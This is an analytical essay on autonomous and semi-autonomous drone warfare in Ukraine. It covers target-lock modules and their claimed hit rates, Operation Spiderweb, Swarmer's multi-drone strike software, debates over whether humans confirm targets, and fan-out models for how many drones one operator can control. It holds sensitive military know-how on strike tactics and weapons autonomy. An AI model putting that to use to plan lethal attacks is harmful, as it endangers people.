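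The price of a module has not fallen with mass production. CSIS gave $50 to $100 for The Fourth Law's module in March 2025, and Le Monde repeated that range in November. By August 2026 The Strategist put the cheapest version at $150. The Vyriy-10 figures imply a cost of about $40 per drone, so $150 may be the price of a single module and $40 the price in factory orders. At $150, the module would make a $407 drone 37 percent more expensive. The hit rate would then have to rise by more than 37 percent, for example from 43 to 59 percent, for the module to lower the cost per hit.

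### The claim of 70 to 80 percent

The most quoted evidence for target lock comes from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation over the last stretch of flight raises the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, and that crews can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed with these success rates. Their agreement is some evidence, but CSIS did not count sorties, and some of the interviewees sell the technology.

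The drones-per-target figures follow roughly from the hit rates. If each drone hits with probability *p*, one hit takes 1/*p* drones on average. For at least a 90 percent chance of a hit, a crew needs enough drones, *n*, to bring the chance that they all miss, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, down to 10 percent or less. The table applies both formulas to the midpoints of CSIS's two ranges and to two rates from the field.

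| Hit rate | Drones per hit, on average | Drones for a 90% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (CSIS, without the software) | 6.7 | 15 |
| 43% (Jajcay's team, without the software) | 2.3 | 5 |
| 50% (Nemesis brigade's first strikes with TFL-1) | 2.0 | 4 |
| 75% (CSIS, with the software) | 1.3 | 2 |

The old figure of eight or nine drones corresponds to a hit rate of 11 to 12.5 percent, near the bottom of CSIS's range. The formulas assume that each attempt is independent, but a jammer that stopped one drone will probably stop the next. A crew without target lock might therefore send 15 drones at a well-protected truck and miss with all of them.

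CSIS describes the improvement in hit rates as "three to four times", which fits only the top of its old range of 10 to 20 percent. Rising from 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent is a 3.5- to 4-fold increase. Starting from 10 percent, the increase is seven- to eightfold, and between the midpoints of the two ranges, 15 and 75 percent, it is fivefold.

The starting rate is therefore the weakest part of the claim. In the same study, front-line operators say that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. Jajcay's 43 percent falls within the skilled range. A pilot who already hits 40 percent of the time would less than double that rate by reaching 75 percent. The software would then mainly help weak pilots perform like strong ones, which is useful to an army that trains pilots in a hurry but would not make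 every crew five times as effective.

The Fourth Law's own claims are more modest, and the company has lowered them slightly. In July 2025 it said that TFL-1 raised mission success by two to five times and cost by 10 to 20 percent. In September it said two to four times, for 10 percent more. It repeated the September figures in February 2026, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s The Fourth Law Secures Investment From Axon to Scale Drone AI*. From a starting rate of 15 percent, a gain of two to four times gives 30 to 60 percent, which is below CSIS's 70 to 80. A fourfold gain is impossible from the 43 percent that Jajcay's team achieved, because even a perfect drone would improve on that rate by only 2.3 times.

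DroneXL calculated from the company's numbers that if drones cost 10 to 20 percent more and hit two to four times as often, each successful strike becomes roughly 40 to 70 percent cheaper. It noted that these were manufacturers' claims, but that procurement offices make decisions on this kind of arithmetic.

### The combat record

In trials of the TFL-1 module, the first 10 launches all hit their targets, including some hidden from the pilot's radio signal, and the unit involved ordered 30 more. The Nemesis brigade then bought 100. The most informative combat result, though from a small sample, comes from a Nemesis pilot with the call sign Jazz, who told Le Monde that roughly half of the first 20 strikes had succeeded.

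A sample of 20 is small, but ten hits is still evidence against CSIS's figure. If the true rate were 75 percent, a crew would score ten or fewer hits only about once in 70 such series. If the true rate were Jajcay's 43 percent, with no help from the software, a crew would score ten or more about a third of the time, so the result is compatible with a moderate gain or none. The result might also understate what the module can do, since the crews were new to it and may have chosen targets that they could not have attacked otherwise.

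Mex, who serves in the 58th Brigade, told Reuters in November 2025 that he had struck what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, and that without the guidance his unit "simply could not hit it". The hit rate for such a target without guidance is close to zero, so the gain cannot be expressed as a multiple. Reuters also reported that Ukraine had rolled out dozens of lock-on systems, some of them in thousands of drones, and that people in the industry thought the software often still needed improvement. Mex's brigade is apparently the one whose commander praised TFL-1 as "a truly effective system" in a UNITED24 Media article about the fundraising of the system's maker, so the praise from soldiers and the company's publicity may partly rest on the same crews.

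Vitaliy Goncharuk, a software executive who once chaired Ukraine's AI committee, was also unimpressed in 2025. He told Euromaidan Press that fibre-optic drones had proved far more effective than AI-based targeting, which often failed in unusual situations. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) argued that AI had not yet transformed the battlefield. Axe (2026) wrote in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI guidance had largely solved the jamming problem that had disillusioned Jajcay. That is hard to reconcile with the National Guard's move to fibre-optic drones in the same months, because units that could reliably finish an attack without a link would have less reason to put up with a heavy spool and a cable that snags.

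Comparing a unit's hit rates before and after it received modules would not reliably show their effect. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology accelerator, said in 2025 that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling, so modules could be helping a great deal while a unit's hit rate stayed flat. Hit rates can also overstate the effect. If crews switch on the software mostly for burning, clearly visible vehicles, as Volkov's did, the hit rate with target lock will be high because the targets were easy.

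A fair test would give the same crews identical drones in the same sector over the same weeks, some with the lock enabled and some without, and choose at random which drone flew next. It would count every launch, including drones lost before the pilot found a target, and use video from another drone to record separately whether each drone reached the right target, exploded and disabled it. Detecting a rise in the hit rate from 15 to 30 percent, the low end of The Fourth Law's claim, would take roughly 120 drones in each group. Armies that use hundreds of thousands of drones a month could supply that many.

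The state's points scheme records confirmed strikes, but calculating a hit rate also requires the number of launches. The scheme also gives extra points for drones with modules, so units have a reason to report those strikes more diligently. Azhnyuk himself has called for standard benchmarks, like those for language models, to measure how AI drones perform in battle.

### Mid-range strike drones

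In 2026 terminal guidance spread from FPV drones to fixed-wing aircraft that attack roads, depots and command posts far behind the front. Axe dates the change to the spring, when these "middle strike" drones began hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 240 kilometres behind the contested area. Ukraine makes tens of thousands of them a year, compared with millions of FPV drones. The Strategist names the Hornet, Darts and RAM-2X among the models and says terminal lock makes them harder to stop by electronic means.

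In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry described how such a drone attacks. An operator flies it to a designated area, where onboard software takes over navigation. Because jamming makes satellite positioning unreliable, the software compares roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images. It searches the camera picture for military equipment, puts a tracking marker on a target it recognises, and steers the drone into a dive.

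The pilot in The Fourth Law's TFL-1 demonstration saw a truck and selected it, whereas in the ministry's description the software assigns the marker. The ministry does not say whether a person confirms the target. Ukraine's stated policy, according to Reuters, is that a human must make any decision to strike.

This technology works better against fixed targets than against convoys. Lyuba Shipovich, head of the Ukrainian drone-training organisation Dignitas, said in 2025 that AI targeting worked best at 40 to 120 kilometres, against valuable fixed objects such as radars and jamming stations. Crews generally avoided it near the front, where the risk of hitting their own side was greater. The strikes on convoys in 2026 suggest that developers have since made progress with vehicles, though a supply road deep in Russian-held territory is still a simpler setting for targeting than a contested tree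 line.

The boundary between short-range and mid-range drones is also becoming less clear. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes the Vyriy 15, an FPV drone with terminal guidance that reportedly hit Russian logistics 110 kilometres away.

### More hits per pilot, still one drone at a time

A pilot who launches eight drones a day, one after another, would average 1.2 hits at a hit rate of 15 percent and six at 75 percent. In that sense, the module lets one pilot do the work of five. The pilot still flies one drone at a time, however, so the span of control stays at one and the crew ratio at three.

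The lock frees very little of the pilot's time. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, about 2 percent of the 15 minutes that Jajcay's team needed for a strike. Terminal guidance is the first of five steps in The Fourth Law's plan. The other four would automate bombing, target recognition, navigation without satellites, and take-off and landing.

A large attack does not require each operator to control many drones. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones that it had smuggled into the country in trucks. Volodymyr Zelensky's address that evening, *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory* (President of Ukraine, 2025), gives the number as 117 drones "with a corresponding number of drone operators involved". Vasyl Maliuk, then head of the SBU, later said that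 each operator was given a specific aircraft as a target (UNN, *Head of the SSU revealed some details of the "Spiderweb" special operation*).

Both statements come from the Ukrainian side, and neither includes a list of who flew which drone. One operator per drone is by far the most natural reading of the two together. On that reading, the span of control was one and the crew ratio was above one, even without counting the planners and the people who built and moved the hidden launchers.

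The operators' commands travelled over Russian mobile-phone networks with a noticeable delay, and CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* explains that the autopilot kept each drone level and on course between commands. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), by the defence-intelligence company Janes, adds that the software could fly a drone through preset points and that operators probably took manual control near the targets.

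The SBU said some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route to a designated target. CSIS found no public confirmation that any drone carried out an AI-assisted strike on its own. If the SBU's account is right, those drones flew the last stretch without a pilot, but people had already chosen the route and the target aircraft. Shipovich also said the AI stabilised the flight and did not choose targets.

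Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, or about one for every three drones. Janes compared video with satellite images and found 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged, or one for every five to eight drones. Several drones may have hit the same aircraft, and the attack on a fifth base, Ukrainka, failed when the munitions exploded on the way there. A higher hit rate would have let the SBU send fewer drones and operators, but each drone would still have needed a pilot.

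## 2024–2025: Swarmer's software and the first reported multi-drone strikes

In early September 2025, three months after Operation Spiderweb, the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian crews had spent much of the past year attacking Russian positions with small groups of drones that coordinated with each other. Alistair MacDonald's story, which the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried, relies mainly on an unnamed senior Ukrainian officer whose unit flies these missions and on Serhii Kupriienko, chief executive of Swarmer, which makes the software. Most later coverage repeats what they said.

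Analysts told MacDonald that they knew of no earlier regular use of swarm technology in combat, though there may have been an isolated case. Israeli military officials told local media in 2021 that they had used a swarm of small drones to find and attack militants in Gaza, but they do not seem to have talked about it since.

### What Swarmer set out to do

Kupriienko and Alex Fink founded Swarmer in May 2023, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025). Kupriienko had led artificial-intelligence work in Ukraine for Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera business. The Air Current, an aviation publication, reported that Swarmer makes only software and adapts it to each type of drone, which takes a few weeks to a few months. The company gets jam-resistant radios, navigation without satellites and terminal guidance from other suppliers.

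In The Vertical Space's *#95 Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer*, a podcast episode recorded shortly after Spiderweb, Kupriienko gave the company's argument that every drone needs at least one pilot and larger ones need three to five people. By his reasoning, an army that wants to fly a million drones needs a million pilots. He had little faith in the target-lock modules of the time. He said units had found that spending $200 on a better radio link helped them more than terminal guidance, which forced crews to retrain.

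Kupriienko also thinks that people coordinate too slowly to fly in groups. In May 2023 he sat in a restaurant with several professional drone pilots and asked how four of them would destroy a building together. They spent 15 minutes insisting that they never worked together. He told them to imagine they could pause the fight, as in a video game, and talk for as long as they liked. Half an hour later they had found useful tactics that they never had time to discuss in the air, such as sending one drone with a penetrating charge and another behind it with a second explosive. Kupriienko said pilots would need ten minutes to agree on that, while computers would need about 15 milliseconds. He added that Swarmer's data showed pilots trying to fly as a group, but never more than three at once.

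The 15 milliseconds assume that the messages get through, which was not always so in combat.

### A three-drone attack on a trench

Ukrainian forces first used Swarmer's software to lay mines, about a year before the Journal's story, though the company dates the software's first combat use a few months earlier, to April 2024. Mine-laying was probably a good first use because people choose the spots in advance and the drones do not have to recognise anything. Units later used the software against Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure.

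The officer said his own unit had used it more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. MacDonald describes a common mission of this kind, against a Russian trench:

1. The operator gives the drones a target zone in which to look for an enemy position, and a command to engage.
2. A reconnaissance drone maps the route.
3. Two drones carrying small bombs follow that route.
4. The drones' software settles which of them releases its bombs over the target, and when.

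These drones are bombers rather than FPV drones that dive into the trench. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, describes large quadcopters that can drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench line, so one "release" may be a whole series. Bombing a trench is easier to automate than an FPV dive because the trench does not move and the drone can fly level above it instead of steering between trees into a doorway. The software makes each drone more expensive, which matters less for a drone that returns and flies again.

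Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, a newsletter published on 1 May, reported that Swarmer had spent the previous six to seven months bringing its system to small drones, starting with groups of ten or more FPVs. That work therefore began around October 2025, after the missions the officer described.

### What the drones exchange

Kupriienko told the Journal that the drones "decide" which of them strikes first. They do this by sharing data about themselves, which software uses to assign the next job. *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) lists location, payload and chances of survival as the factors that determine which drone should continue a mission. Kupriienko told Defense One that the drones can also pass targets to each other, match the type of bomb to the type of target, and film the damage afterwards (*This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*, 2025).

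He defines a swarm by this sharing. As Kryzhanivska reports it, each drone has full information about all the others and can decide independently, so the group has no leader whose loss would stop it. The definition doesn't require flying in formation, although he said on the podcast that generals asked about formations so often that he finally had his engineers add some.

Sharing battery levels lets the drones change the order of attack when one runs low. If bomber A is due to attack first but a headwind has drained its battery so far that it could not get home afterwards, bomber B takes the first place and A turns back. With a separate crew for each drone, A's pilot would have to notice the problem, call B's pilot and agree on a new order. The group copes less well if the reconnaissance drone fails, because a group of three has only one. The bombers might still follow the part of the route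 it had already mapped, but the operator would probably lose the best view of the target.

The officer told MacDonald that at one stage the drones were swapping so much information that they overloaded their network. Message traffic can grow much faster than the number of drones. If each of *n* drones sends a separate update to every other drone, one round of updates takes *n*(*n* − 1) messages, which is 6 for three drones, 56 for eight, 600 for 25 and 9,900 for a hundred. Broadcasting one message to the whole group cuts the number to *n*, but the drones still have to take turns on the same radio channel, and any drone at the edge of the group's range needs another to relay its messages. The usual remedy is to send less, for example a position and a battery level instead of video, and only when something has changed. Zak Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare at King's College London, told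 the Journal that keeping the links between drones stable is likely to be a challenge for every swarm. In April 2026 Swarmer announced a partnership with HIMERA, a Ukrainian maker of jam-resistant radios.

The short links are harder to jam because a neighbouring drone's signal arrives far more strongly than that of a pilot kilometres away. The drones can therefore keep coordinating where the operator can no longer reach them, but the operator still needs the long link to approve a target.

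### From nine people to three

Three people run a typical mission: a planner, a drone operator and a navigator. Without the software, the officer said, it would take nine people, or three ordinary teams.

| | Three separate crews | One crew with Swarmer's software |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | 3 | 3 |
| People | 9 | 3 |
| Pilots or operators | 3 | 1 |
| Span of control | 1 | 3 |
| Crew ratio | 3 | 1 |

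The officer's list leaves out the technician and sapper who were part of the bomber crew in Ukrainska Pravda's night-time account, and software does neither job. Two bomber crews of four and a reconnaissance crew of three would total 11 people. If one technician and one sapper could serve all three drones in the new arrangement, the crew would be five. That would cut the crew from 3.7 people per drone to 1.7, a reduction of a little over half instead of two thirds. The officer may have left out the ground staff on both sides of his comparison, or only on one.

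One operator can probably still control three drones during the attack, when losing control would be most likely, because the software flies the bombers and the single reconnaissance drone provides the only picture that needs close attention. This may not be true of larger groups. The officer said that other units had used as many as eight drones, but he gave no crew size for those missions. Eight drones searching for several targets would produce several pictures at once.

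Defense One reported that staffing fell from nine operators to three, and Cherevko also wrote of nine operators, but in the officer's account nine and three are the sizes of the whole crew. The number of people directing drones fell from three to one.

Some soldiers disliked the software because it could reduce the need for pilots, which is also why the army might want it. Kupriienko said on The Vertical Space that pilots asked whether they would be sent to the trenches once the drones could fly themselves. Swarmer therefore presents its product as a way for each operator to do more. An operator with ten drones over the destination can take manual control of one to strike, or leave the strike to the automatic system.

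### When the operator gives the command to engage

The most important sentence in MacDonald's story is ambiguous. He wrote that the operator gives the drones a target zone "and the command to engage when it is spotted", where "it" is the enemy position. This could mean that the operator gives the command once the position is spotted, or that the operator gives it beforehand and the drones engage once the position is spotted.

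If they go with "gives", the operator waits until the reconnaissance drone has found a position, looks at the picture and then orders the attack (the confirmed-target reading). If they go with "engage", the operator gives the order in advance and it applies to whatever position the drones find (the standing-order reading). Under the standing-order reading, software judges whether the camera shows an enemy trench, and the mission fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon system. Whether marking a zone is enough to satisfy the law of war is a separate question.

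Swarmer told the Journal that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger. That description could also apply to a human giving a standing order, although it sounds more like a human confirming a target.

Kupriienko had described both arrangements on The Vertical Space three months earlier. In what he called "seek and hit", the operator marks an area and perhaps 10 or 15 drones fly there, avoiding places the operator has ruled out. The operator watches the video, picks each target and locks onto it, without caring which drone will hit it. A drone with an anti-infantry charge attacks the soldiers, and another attacks the vehicle. In the "kill box", an officer marks an area and takes responsibility for it containing no civilians or friendly troops, and the drones search it for vehicles. The Air Current listed the same two options.

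His reasons for having two modes favour the confirmed-target reading of the trench mission. He linked "seek and hit" to the first 10 to 15 kilometres, where the risk of hitting friendly forces is higher, and placed his example of a kill box 35 kilometres away. A trench held by infantry is likely to be in the nearer zone. The crew may also have known about the trench before take-off, as bomber crews often do, in which case "looking for" it would mean little more than flying there. However, MacDonald did write that the drones look for the position, and Swarmer was offering the kill box at the time. A mission log showing when the operator gave the command and when the trench was first sighted would show which reading is correct.

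Even with a confirmed target, the drones' software chooses when to release the bombs, so there is a delay after approval. If the soldiers in the trench try to surrender during that time, someone has to notice and stop the group. Kupriienko has given different answers on whether that is possible. On the podcast he said that a "big red button" can stop a swarm. In a later interview, which Kryzhanivska summarises, he said that an operator can intervene when something goes wrong with one drone, but that intervention is impossible with a swarm. Both may be true if he meant that nobody can correct the drones one by one but a single command can halt the whole group, though that command would still need a working link to reach them.

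### Swarmer's account of responsibility

Kupriienko says that the technology frees operators from micromanaging the drones but that they remain responsible. In an interview with the Ukrainian outlet NV, quoted by Kryzhanivska, he described ten drones ordered to find and strike tanks or electronic-warfare systems in a designated area. Whoever assigns the task must make sure that no civilians are there, he said, just as an officer must before firing Grad rockets. The drones "operate within predefined priorities" and do not decide for themselves what to do.

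The comparison with rocket artillery holds for who is responsible for the area, but less well for what that person can foresee. Rockets land within a couple of minutes of the order, while drones flying 35 kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour take 35 minutes. Kupriienko's example of a kill box is 500 metres on each side, or 25 hectares, and the officer has to be confident that no civilian car will enter it during those 35 minutes. Drones that pick out vehicles may spare other things in the area that rockets would hit, but that depends on how often the software is wrong, and Swarmer does not appear to have published an error rate. Kupriienko told NV that mistakes are possible and that his company tests as carmakers test self-driving cars, tracing each error to its cause.

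Fink, who runs Swarmer's American business, has described a narrower role for the software. AFP reported his account two weeks after Kryzhanivska's article, in a story Malay Mail published as *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?* (2026). In one mode, the drones fly to an area by themselves and human pilots then take over to attack by hand. In the other, operators select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes. People choose the target in both modes, and his account includes no kill box. Fink said that nobody could yet trust the technology to decide "what's a valid target" and that the company did not want it to. Fink and Westlake wrote in September 2026 that the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision on whether to engage.

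Fink may have been describing current practice and Kupriienko a possibility, since Kupriienko began his example with the word "imagine". But in 2025 both Kupriienko and The Air Current had presented the kill box as a normal way to use the product. An earlier company profile, Mind.ua's *Lords of the Swarm*, contains the same tension. It reports that a human makes the final decision to strike, but also quotes Kupriienko as saying that a person should be "responsible for key decisions", which could include decisions made by software.

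Several retellings of the Journal's story omitted or understated the operator's role. Cherevko opened with drones that coordinate attacks "without direct operator control" and wrote that the reconnaissance drone identifies the target, whereas the Journal said only that this drone maps the route. TechUkraine's *How Ukraine is Using Autonomous Drone Swarms in Combat* (2025) went further and said the final strike decision was delegated to the drones' algorithm. MacDonald reported that the drones decided which of them would drop its bombs and when, but on either reading of his sentence, a person had marked the zone and ordered an attack.

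### How large the groups were

The figures for group size describe very different things, from combat missions to claims about what the software could handle.

| Drones in a group | What the figure describes | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | usual combat mission | the officer, about his own unit, 2025 |
| up to 8 | combat missions by others | the same officer, second-hand, 2025 |
| up to 25 | tests | Kupriienko, 2025 |
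| more than 100 | a test in preparation | Swarmer, 2025 |
| up to 690 | claimed capacity, split into groups by role | Kupriienko, 2026 |

Only the first figure comes from someone describing his own missions. Repetition has since made the figure of eight seem better established. In an interview for Scroll.media's *Swarmer Raises $15 Million. We Spoke to the Company's Co-Founder About It*, Kupriienko said he needed the General Staff's approval to disclose how many drones the system could combine, and referred readers to the Journal. The editors then added a note, based on the officer's remark about other units, that Swarmer had combined up to eight drones in real combat.

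An early Mind.ua profile of Swarmer reported that the company could "technically" launch 100 drones and that the hard part was teaching them to communicate. In September 2025, Swarmer was still preparing a test of that size.

Robert Tollast of RUSI told MacDonald that the Ukrainian operations fell short of what many people would consider a full swarm, which could mean hundreds of drones moving together and reacting on their own. He added that "even a small level of autonomous teaming would be impressive". His objection is partly about size. If a swarm only has to share information and divide tasks after launch, three drones are enough, provided the software worked as the officer said. Kupriienko applies the same test, telling The Vertical Space that switching an operator between many drones is not swarming.

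### A hundred missions or a hundred thousand

Swarmer's own mission counts are far larger than any in the officer's account. Kupriienko told Defense One in September 2025 that soldiers had conducted more than 70,000 operations with the software. Euromaidan Press reported more than 82,000 in mid-October. By the time the company filed to go public, the count had passed 100,000, according to Odessa Journal.

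The officer's unit had used the software somewhat more than 100 times in about a year. At that rate, it would take about 700 units to reach 70,000 missions. Some units may have flown many more than his, but it is more likely that Swarmer also counts other kinds of flight. Its main customers are drone manufacturers, which license the software and build it into their own aircraft, so a drone flying alone on reconnaissance could add to the total. The 70,000 missions therefore can't be treated as a count of multi-drone strikes.

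The count's growth is also odd. It grew by an average of about 4,000 a month from April 2024 to September 2025, then by 12,000 in roughly one month. At the faster pace it would have passed 200,000 by September 2026, but at the end of that month Fink and Westlake still wrote "more than 100,000". Either nobody had updated the figure since the share sale or use of the software had slowed.

Swarmer had financial reasons to want large numbers. It announced a $15 million investment in mid-September 2025, about two weeks after the Journal's story, and raised about the same amount when it listed on the Nasdaq in March 2026. The officer is a better source because he gave three drones as his own norm, rather than leading with the eight that others had flown, and volunteered the story about the overloaded network. But he is one anonymous man describing his own unit, and no one outside Swarmer and its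 users appears to have published data on these missions.

Other Ukrainians in the field spoke as if swarms had not arrived. At a conference in Lviv in spring 2026, the military expert Yury Fedorenko said that everyone he talked to about swarms wanted to know where they were, according to Malay Mail. Danylo Tsvok, head of the defence ministry's AI centre, told AFP that drone swarms were "currently in the testing phase". Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law, who sells a different kind of autonomy, called them "totally overhyped". They were probably thinking of dozens or hundreds of drones, which would exclude three bombers over a trench. Kupriienko himself conceded that spring that cooperative autonomy was not yet widespread. By November 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine was promoting a simpler technique. In its *Multi-drone control* (2026), one operator sends a group of cargo drones along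 automatically planned routes and switches between them to fly the final minutes by hand.

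## 2026: how many drones one operator controls in practice

In August 2026, Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reported that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit that flies heavy bomber drones along the whole front, assigns up to five of them to a single pilot. Route-planning software gets the bombers to targets 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, a flight of more than 25 minutes. The pilot connects to each one for a few minutes to line up the strike, then moves on to the next. Without the software, a mass raid needs a pilot for every drone.

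The figure of five comes second-hand from a report by the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka, and the article quotes nobody from the unit about it. "Up to five" is also a maximum, and the usual number may be lower. Three months earlier, the unit's deputy commander for unmanned systems, who goes by Yuriy-Phoenix, described his pilots' software in LB.ua's *How UAV pilot training has evolved over four years of war* (2026). He said the unit's own programmers wrote it for bombers flown over Starlink satellite links and that it helps pilots drop more accurately. He did not mention one pilot flying several aircraft, so the practice may have been new in August, or limited to certain raids.

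### Why the gain comes in transit

A bomber drone pilot has little to do on the way to the target. In Mezha's *Strikes at 60 km, mining of rear areas and air evacuation*, an interview from 2025 or earlier, Pavel Laktionov, deputy commander of the Nemesis unit, compares the job to flying a Boeing. The pilot sets up a programme and an autopilot, and takes the controls only when something hits the drone or jamming interferes. An FPV pilot steers for almost the whole flight.

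The autopilot had already relieved the bomber pilot of steering by hand, but the pilot still had to stay with one aircraft for the whole flight. The new software mainly schedules the pilot's time. It has to plan routes for several bombers, show where each one is, and switch the pilot between them. Remote control makes this easier. Lasar's Group has launched aircraft remotely since May 2022, and a pilot using a satellite link can in principle connect to bombers from several launch sites.

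Cargo flights follow the same pattern with less risk, since nobody has to recognise a target. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says the Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion, were among the first to use multi-drone control systematically for supplies. The operator marks an area on a map, and the system calculates routes that keep the drones apart. The drones take off one after another, so they arrive at different times and the operator can fly the final minutes of each delivery in turn.

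The ministry reports that the battalion's deliveries doubled within a month, but does not give the number of flights, pilots or drones per pilot. If pilots had been the only bottleneck and each had handled five drones at a time, deliveries should have risen nearly fivefold. The doubling suggests either that each pilot handled about two drones, or that something else soon became scarce, such as drones, charged batteries or people to load them. Deliveries may also have risen simply because the battalion received more drones that month.

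The ministry overstates when it says these drones are invulnerable to electronic warfare. They do not need satellite navigation, but the operator needs a working link for the manual part of the flight. The ministry also credits "secure communications" with keeping the drones oriented, which may mean that they calculate their position from the radio link. If so, breaking the link by jamming would disable both navigation and control.

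### Reconnaissance

Andrii Chulyk, chief executive of Sine Engineering, a Ukrainian company that sells autonomy modules for drones, told Oboronka that reconnaissance, rather than strikes, makes up 70 to 80 percent of the current need for autonomy. He did not explain how he measured this, and his company sells modules for reconnaissance. With such a module, a Mavic (a small commercial quadcopter made in China) flies to an observation point by itself, works there for 30 to 40 minutes and returns. The pilot only turns the camera, so one operator can run several drones.

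His percentage is plausible because strikes depend on someone finding targets first. Phoenix told LB.ua that a reconnaissance flight can mean three hours of scanning, that strike pilots have nowhere to fly without it, and that some units have no aerial reconnaissance of their own. A pilot with five bombers needs up to five confirmed targets at about the same time, so a unit that automates its bombers will need more reconnaissance.

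A reconnaissance drone spends most of its flight observing, though, so automating the trip there and back saves the operator little time if they must watch the video throughout. One person can run several such drones only by checking each feed occasionally, or by leaving the watching to colleagues or to software that flags vehicles.

### The estimate from robotics research

Robotics researchers have a standard formula for "fan-out", the number of machines one person can operate. It comes from *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), by the Brigham Young University computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich. The formula uses neglect time, which is how long a robot can be left alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to deal with it.

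drones per operator = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

One person could in theory look after eleven robots if each needs 5 minutes of attention in every 55.

Those numbers roughly fit Lasar's Group. Suppose a bomber flies 25 minutes each way without the operator's attention, and the "few minutes" of the strike are five. The formula gives (50 + 5) ÷ 5 = 11 drones, more than twice the reported maximum.

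Suppose the reconnaissance drone flies for 5 minutes each way and the operator watches its picture for 35 minutes in between. The formula then gives (10 + 35) ÷ 35, or about 1.3 drones per operator. If the operator looks at the picture for only one minute in every five, watching takes 7 minutes of the operator's time and the formula gives about six drones.

The bomber result is sensitive to its assumptions:

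| Assumption about the bombers | Minutes alone | Minutes of attention or waiting | Drones per pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes per strike, nothing else | 50 | 5 | 11 |
| One-way flight to a target 60 km away | 43 | 5 | 9.6 |
| Pilot also checks each bomber for 30 seconds every ten minutes | 47.5 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Ten minutes per strike | 50 | 10 | 6 |
| Five bombers reach their targets together | 50 | 15 on average | 4.3 |

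The second row assumes the same speed as the first, 84 kilometres an hour (35 kilometres in 25 minutes). It leaves out the return flight because Phoenix described flights of up to 65 kilometres as one-way, with special aircraft. By the formula, a pilot would handle exactly five bombers if each took up 12.5 minutes of the pilot's time. Each could easily take that long if the "few minutes" leave out the launch, a second bombing run or time spent finding the target in the picture.

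### Why five and not eleven

A pilot with eleven bombers would be busy for all 55 minutes, and each drone would have to arrive just as the pilot finished with the one before. Raids rarely work like that. If five bombers leave together for neighbouring targets, they arrive together, and the fifth waits 20 minutes while the pilot deals with the other four. It has to hover near the target on a battery that must also get it home. The bombers are loud and show up on radar, and Mezha reports that Russian interceptor drones now bring them down in large numbers. Launching at five-minute intervals avoids the queue, but the first explosion then warns everyone at the remaining targets.

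In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell tested how much such waiting matters. They put twelve people, mostly military personnel or officer cadets, in charge of four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft flew planned routes by themselves. The participants changed plans when something unexpected happened and, at most levels of automation, armed and fired the weapons. At the highest level, the software armed and fired them unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds.

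Aircraft waited over four minutes on average when the operator had not noticed they needed help, against 35 seconds when they were in a queue. Participants forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling, or let one fly into a danger area. When Cummings and Mitchell added these waits to the fan-out formula, the predicted number of aircraft per operator fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. The drop was smallest at the highest level of automation, where operators no longer armed or fired the weapons. They still had to judge whether the software's actions were appropriate and change plans and routes, and they still overlooked aircraft that needed help.

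Cutting eleven bombers by 36 to 67 percent leaves about four to seven, a range that includes the reported five. This match is weak support because the range depends on the assumed five minutes, the experiment had only three people at each level of automation, and the researchers warn against generalising from it.

Earlier research found that operators perform much worse when they are busy more than 70 percent of the time. A pilot with five bombers and five minutes per strike would be busy for 25 minutes in every 55, or 45 percent of the time. With seven bombers it would be 64 percent, and with eight 73 percent. Based on workload alone, a pilot could handle seven, but a pilot with five has more time to deal with a jammed drone or a target that has moved.

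Switching between drones takes effort too. When a pilot connects to the next bomber, its camera shows an unfamiliar place from an unfamiliar angle, and the pilot has to work out where the target is and what lies around it. Olsen and Goodrich thought this reorientation was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots. They expected it to be harder with robots of different kinds. Lasar's Group flies four or five models with different communication systems, so a pilot there would presumably do better with five identical bombers.

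Operators' trust in their drones also affects how many they can control. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into how long a robot can manage alone and how long its operator thinks it can. In the study, the two most common older models both overestimated the number of robots a person could handle. The further an operator's estimate was from the robot's real ability, the further that number fell below its upper limit. A bomber pilot who has seen drones lost to jamming will probably check on them in flight, and the 30-second checks in the table cut the number of drones one pilot can control from eleven to about seven.

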